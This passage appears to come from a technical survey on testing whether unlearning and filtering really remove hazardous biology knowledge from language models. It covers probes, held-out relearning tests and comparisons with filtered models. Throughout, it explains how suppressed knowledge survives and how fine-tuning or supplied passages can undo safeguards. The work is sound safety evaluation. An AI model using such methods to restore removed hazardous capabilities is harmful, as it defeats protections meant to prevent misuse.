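The NPO model's first choices look like guesses, but its second choices are correct far too often for a model without the knowledge. It behaves like Model K, whose second-ranked letter was correct whenever A was wrong. The NPO model's MMLU score is also close to chance, so the training seems to have damaged its ability to choose a letter on any subject while leaving much of its biology knowledge in place.

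RMU held up much better, but perhaps only because the model can no longer answer even harmless questions once hazardous biology has come up. Pan and Wang also asked the models MMLU questions after a conversation about WMDP-Bio questions. The RMU model's MMLU score fell from 55.22% to 22.95%, whereas a conversation about sociology raised it slightly. Its low biology score in conversation is therefore weak evidence of how much biology knowledge it retains.

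## Probes and further training

A model that scores near chance under every prompt may still have the hazardous knowledge. Researchers who have the weights can look for it by using probes to read the model's internal activity, or by training the model further and checking whether the knowledge returns. Both methods can mislead, because a probe can pick up cues from the prompt and further training can teach the model the facts it was meant to reveal.

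### Reading an answer from internal activity

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from that list, such as which answer is right. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run the model on many inputs and save the hidden state at one layer and one token position for each input. They label the saved states and train the classifier on them, without changing the model's own weights.

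For a four-choice question, the probe computes one weighted sum per letter and converts the four sums into probabilities:

$$P(i \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot h + b_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{w_j \cdot h + b_j}}.$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, and training adjusts the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b_i$ for each letter. If the probe picks the right letter on questions outside its training set, the hidden state must contain information about the right answer.

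Li and colleagues used probes of this kind on models unlearned with RMU because a model can contain information that its output doesn't show. They trained the probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was only slightly above chance at every layer. They concluded that RMU had changed the model enough to prevent recall, rather than just masking the knowledge.

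The result is evidence against the simplest kind of hiding, in which the model computes the right letter and suppresses it only at the end. But the test may have been too weak to detect much else. Each of Zephyr's hidden states contains 4,096 numbers, so a four-way probe has over 16,000 weights to learn from about 637 biology questions. It can fit those questions perfectly without finding a pattern that holds for the rest. Testing on the other half reveals this overfitting, but a score near chance may mean only that the probe had too few training examples. With about 637 test questions, the standard error is 1.7 points, so the best of several dozen layers can beat 25% by a few points through luck.

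Such low scores are also odd because always choosing the longest option gets 46% on WMDP-Bio. If the prompts listed the options, as in Li and colleagues' ordinary test, a probe that could read their lengths from the hidden state should have scored well above chance without any biology knowledge. Either the probe couldn't find this cue, or RMU had scrambled the hidden states so badly that the cue was gone. In both cases, the low scores are weak evidence about biology knowledge in particular.

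An evaluator can test a probe's sensitivity by also training it on the original model. Zephyr answered 63.7% of the biology questions correctly before RMU. If a probe on that model also scores around 60%, the probe can detect the knowledge when it is present, and its failure on the unlearned model is stronger evidence that the knowledge is absent.

### What a probe can miss or misread

A probe measures the activations that a prompt produces, not the weights. RMU changes only three layers, so the other layers may still contain the facts but be unable to use them because their input is too scrambled. Later work recovered much of the knowledge from models unlearned with RMU.

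The knowledge may also be in the hidden state in a form that a linear probe can't read. Suppose two numbers in the state are each either 1 or −1, and the right answer is "yes" when they match and "no" when they differ. No weighted sum of the two numbers gives the right answer in all four cases, but later layers of the model can recover it by combining them nonlinearly.

Probes can also succeed for the wrong reasons. *LUMOS* (2026) avoids answer letters by giving the model a question and one answer, and training a probe at each layer to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In a baking test, "What makes dough rise? Yeast" would be a correct example and "What makes dough rise? Salt" an incorrect one. The incorrect answers come from the model's own mistakes where possible. If the correct ones come from the benchmark, the probe may learn to tell them apart by writing style. *LUMOS* reports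 the average probability of "correct" that the probe assigns to correct answers. A probe that rates every answer as correct would score well on this measure, so readers also need its results on incorrect answers.

A probe can read information from a model's hidden state well before the model uses it. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a probe on the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia identified almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural after 512 steps of pretraining, while the model's choice of verb form was still at chance. The paper explains that the probe and the output layer read the hidden state along different directions, and that the model begins to express the information once those directions align.

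This harmless example shows that a model can contain usable information even when its output is at chance. It doesn't show that the model has stored a fact, because the prompt already reveals whether the subject is "dog" or "dogs". A suppressed model should therefore be compared with a model that never learned the hazardous material. Anything a probe recovers from that second model comes from the prompt, related knowledge or the probe's own training, so only a higher probe score on the suppressed model suggests that the knowledge survived.

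### Teaching a fact or revealing it

An evaluator might train a suppressed model on a text about yeast and find that it then answers "What makes dough rise?" correctly. The training may have revealed a fact that was already in the weights or taught it from scratch, and the score would be the same either way.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether unlearning removes facts or only makes the model reluctant to produce them. The facts are independent, so knowing all but one doesn't help in guessing the last. After unlearning, the facts are split at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$, and the model is retrained on $T$ and tested on $V$. The model can't learn the facts in $V$ from $T$, but retraining on $T$ may bring them back if unlearning only made the model reluctant to produce facts of this kind.

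Suppose Model K learned the founding years of 100 invented bakeries and then went through suppression, while Model N never saw the years. Both now score at chance on four-choice questions about the years. An evaluator trains both models on 80 of the bakeries and tests them on all 100.

| | All 100 before retraining | The 80 used in retraining | The other 20 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model K, knowledge hidden | 25 right | 80 right | 17 right |
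| Model N, never learned | 25 right | 80 right | 5 right |

Only the other 20 bakeries distinguish the models, because the evaluator has just taught both models the answers for the 80. A guesser would get 17 or more of those 20 right less than once in 30 million attempts, so Model K must have known founding years that the retraining never mentioned.

The design rests on a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, let $\theta$ be the model's original weights, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. Deeb and Roger count the information as removed if and only if

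$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true year had been 1949, the unlearned weights would not differ in any predictable way. Nobody can measure this directly on a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on $V$ as an approximation. High accuracy means the information must still be there, while accuracy near chance only suggests that it is gone.

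### What the held-out facts showed

Deeb and Roger mainly tested three ways of suppressing knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3: a method based on gradient ascent, training on wrong answers, and RMU. The facts came from MMLU, from a list of twentieth-century events and their years, and from a reduced version of WMDP. They reduced WMDP because some of its questions rely on the same piece of information, so retraining on one could have taught the model the answer to another.

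They report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep by no more than 5%. In the same test, retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released.

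The recovery rate slightly overstates the result because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 80%, a model that knows nothing and scores 25% by guessing still has a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% corresponds to a score of about 70%, which is about 83% of the original's knowledge after correcting both scores for guessing. By either measure, most of the knowledge had survived.

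Two controls support this conclusion. In the first, Deeb and Roger generated random names and years of birth, which no model could have known. Retraining an ordinary model on some of these birthdays never raised its accuracy on the others above 31.2%. This is a little above chance, but it is the best of several attempts, so learning some of the facts gave the model little or no help with the others. In the second, they built a model that hid birthdays by putting the information into one half of its layers and training only the other half to suppress it. Retraining this model on some of the hidden birthdays raised its accuracy on the others from 35% to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge in at least one case where the researchers knew it was there.

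The birthdays gave a different result when Deeb and Roger first taught them to a model through further training, then applied the three suppression methods. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two had rates below 35%. If the original model answers nearly every question correctly, that is about what an ignorant model would get by guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned late in training are less deeply embedded and easier to undo. Tests that first teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does with its fictional authors, may therefore make a suppression method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

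A low score on $V$ still can't prove that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so training on some facts might not bring back the others. Their design also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which can't easily be split into independent pieces. This is a serious gap for a developer who wants to remove a model's ability to plan or troubleshoot laboratory work.

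### Comparing with a model that never learned

These results date from 2024 and concern the unlearning methods of that time. Later research has made more use of relearning time, the amount of training a model needs to reach the score or loss of an ordinary model. Deeb and Roger were sceptical of this measurement because it lacked a reliable baseline. If a model regains its old score after 1,000 steps, one can't tell from that number alone whether the knowledge was hidden or the subject is quick to learn.

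A model trained without the relevant documents provides a baseline for how quickly a similar model learns the subject for the first time, with whatever help it gets from related subjects and general skill at answering questions. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) calls such data-filtered models the "gold standard" in its comparisons of relearning. If a suppressed model relearns the subject much faster than the filtered model learns it, the suppressed model probably kept some of the knowledge.

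In the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, the same encyclopedia text that undid circuit breaking left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. If the text had taught the missing biology, the filtered models' scores should have risen too. The circuit-broken models must already have had the knowledge, and training on the text only removed what was blocking it.

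A company that downloads a circuit-broken model and trains it on its own documents could also restore hazardous knowledge by accident.

Training on scientific papers about the suppressed subject is a harder test. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the models with safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier methods had usually failed within several hundred steps. The papers include those behind the WMDP-Bio questions, so the training teaches the models some of the answers, and a rising score alone wouldn't show that knowledge had been hidden. The experiment is still informative because the results differ between the filtered and circuit-broken models.

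Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens the models were trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think finding enough good text on a truly dangerous subject may be harder, but they don't know how much the quality of the text affects the result. They also tested only one model size and one subject.

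A filtered model still has some knowledge of the filtered subject. O'Brien and colleagues removed the guessable questions from WMDP-Bio, and their strongly filtered model still scored about 35% on the rest. Some relevant text gets past any filter, and knowledge of neighbouring subjects helps with some questions. A filter can also remove harmless background that would have made the subject easier to learn.

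*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* measures how ignorant a filtered model is, without retraining it, by estimating how much computation an ordinary training run would need to reach the same loss on medical text. Loss is lower the better a model predicts each next token. For models of 1.8 billion parameters, removing whole medical documents gave the same loss as an ordinary run with about a thirtieth of the computation. Removing individual medical tokens reduced that to less than a seven-thousandth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering, although these models are tiny by 2026 standards.

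The same models scored around chance on two medical exams. In free-form answers to consumer health questions, models trained with token filtering were ten times less likely to be correct. Together, low knowledge as measured by loss, chance-level letter choices and poor written answers make ignorance a much better explanation than the letter score alone would.

### When slow relearning isn't ignorance

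Two studies measured how many tokens of text on the suppressed subject a model needed to match the loss of an ordinary, unfiltered model. *Beyond Data Filtering* tried to remove knowledge of biology from models trained on Wikipedia. Its own method steers that knowledge into a small set of weights during pretraining and then sets those weights to zero. Glarou and Jaggi tried to remove knowledge of medicine with their method of suppression during pretraining.

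| Method | Tokens to relearn biology (254 million parameters) | Tokens to relearn medicine (1.03 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 85 million or 92 million | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | – | 0.23 million |
| RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million |
| The study's own method | 92 million | 2.09 million |

The biology column gives two figures for document filtering, one for a filter that removed only biology and one for a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Removing these related subjects slowed relearning by only 8%, so missing background doesn't seem to matter much here. The RMU model needed about a seventh as much text as the filtered models to relearn the subject, which suggests that much of its biology knowledge had survived. The study's own method matched the stricter filter.

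The results for medicine are harder to interpret. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, so RMU had little medical knowledge left to hide, and it made relearning only about 1.5 times as slow as filtering alone. Their own method made it 20 times as slow. Missing knowledge can't explain a slowdown that large, because the filtered model had little medical knowledge to lose.

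Part of the difference could be real, because the filtered model still learned some medicine from the remaining text. The models' starting points don't explain the difference. Before any retraining, the RMU model was worse at predicting correct answers to medical questions than the model trained with Glarou and Jaggi's method, yet it reached the ordinary model's loss on medical papers almost 14 times as fast. Besides removing what the model knew, their method evidently makes medicine harder to learn. In a longer experiment, the method's advantage over token filtering on medical questions had disappeared by the end.

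Relearning a subject faster than an ignorant model can therefore show that a suppressed model still has the knowledge. Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because the suppression method may have made the model worse at learning that subject. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that a model's relearning speed can change while its knowledge stays the same. This challenges the idea that missing information alone explains the slower recovery in *Deep Ignorance*. It doesn't affect the finding that encyclopedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but it weakens any claim that those models' durability measures ignorance.

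The table also shows why token counts from different studies aren't comparable. The filtered models needed 85 million tokens in one study and 0.10 million in the other. The studies used different subjects, models and texts, and Glarou and Jaggi reported the fastest recovery they could find for each model. If a developer announces that a safeguard withstands a certain number of tokens, that figure applies only to the attempt tested, and a more skilled attempt might need far fewer.

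For open-weight models, resistance to further training on dangerous biology may matter more than whether the model lacks that knowledge to begin with. A developer who wants to delay misuse benefits if the model learns the material slowly, whatever the reason.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A model without any of the hazardous knowledge can still use information that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with an open-book test of 1,000 questions. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without a particular paper's abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

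Filtering had removed facts about the subject but not the ability to read a technical passage and find the answer in it. In the baking example, a model that has never read about yeast can still answer "What makes dough rise?" if the prompt includes a page from a cookbook.

A closed-book test such as WMDP, which supplies no source text, measures only what a model can recall. Many language models can now search the web, and a low WMDP score doesn't show how such a model would perform when it can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone with access to the same search tool could find the same text without the model. A model that only repeats the text therefore adds little danger, but one that can explain it to a novice, combine it with other sources and correct the user's mistakes may add a lot.

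The open-book test doesn't measure that second kind of help, because its questions are meant to be trivial for anyone who has read the abstract. Good scores show that the filtered models could extract a stated fact, but not that they could apply it to a new problem, which may require the background that filtering removed. A better test would supply a passage, ask questions that take several further steps to answer, and compare filtered and unfiltered models.

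Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helps, because it interferes with the model's reading of passages about the hazardous subject in the prompt. But no model that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training on the subject combined with such a passage. Circuit breaking also makes the model less useful to legitimate users, such as a biologist who needs it to read and summarize a paper.

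Filtering comes close to achieving suppression if that means only that a model can't recall certain facts. To prevent anyone from getting the model's help with those facts, the developer also has to control what information reaches the model and who can use it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could train it without dual-use biology, keep the relevant documents in a separate database, and let the model consult them only when working for trusted users.
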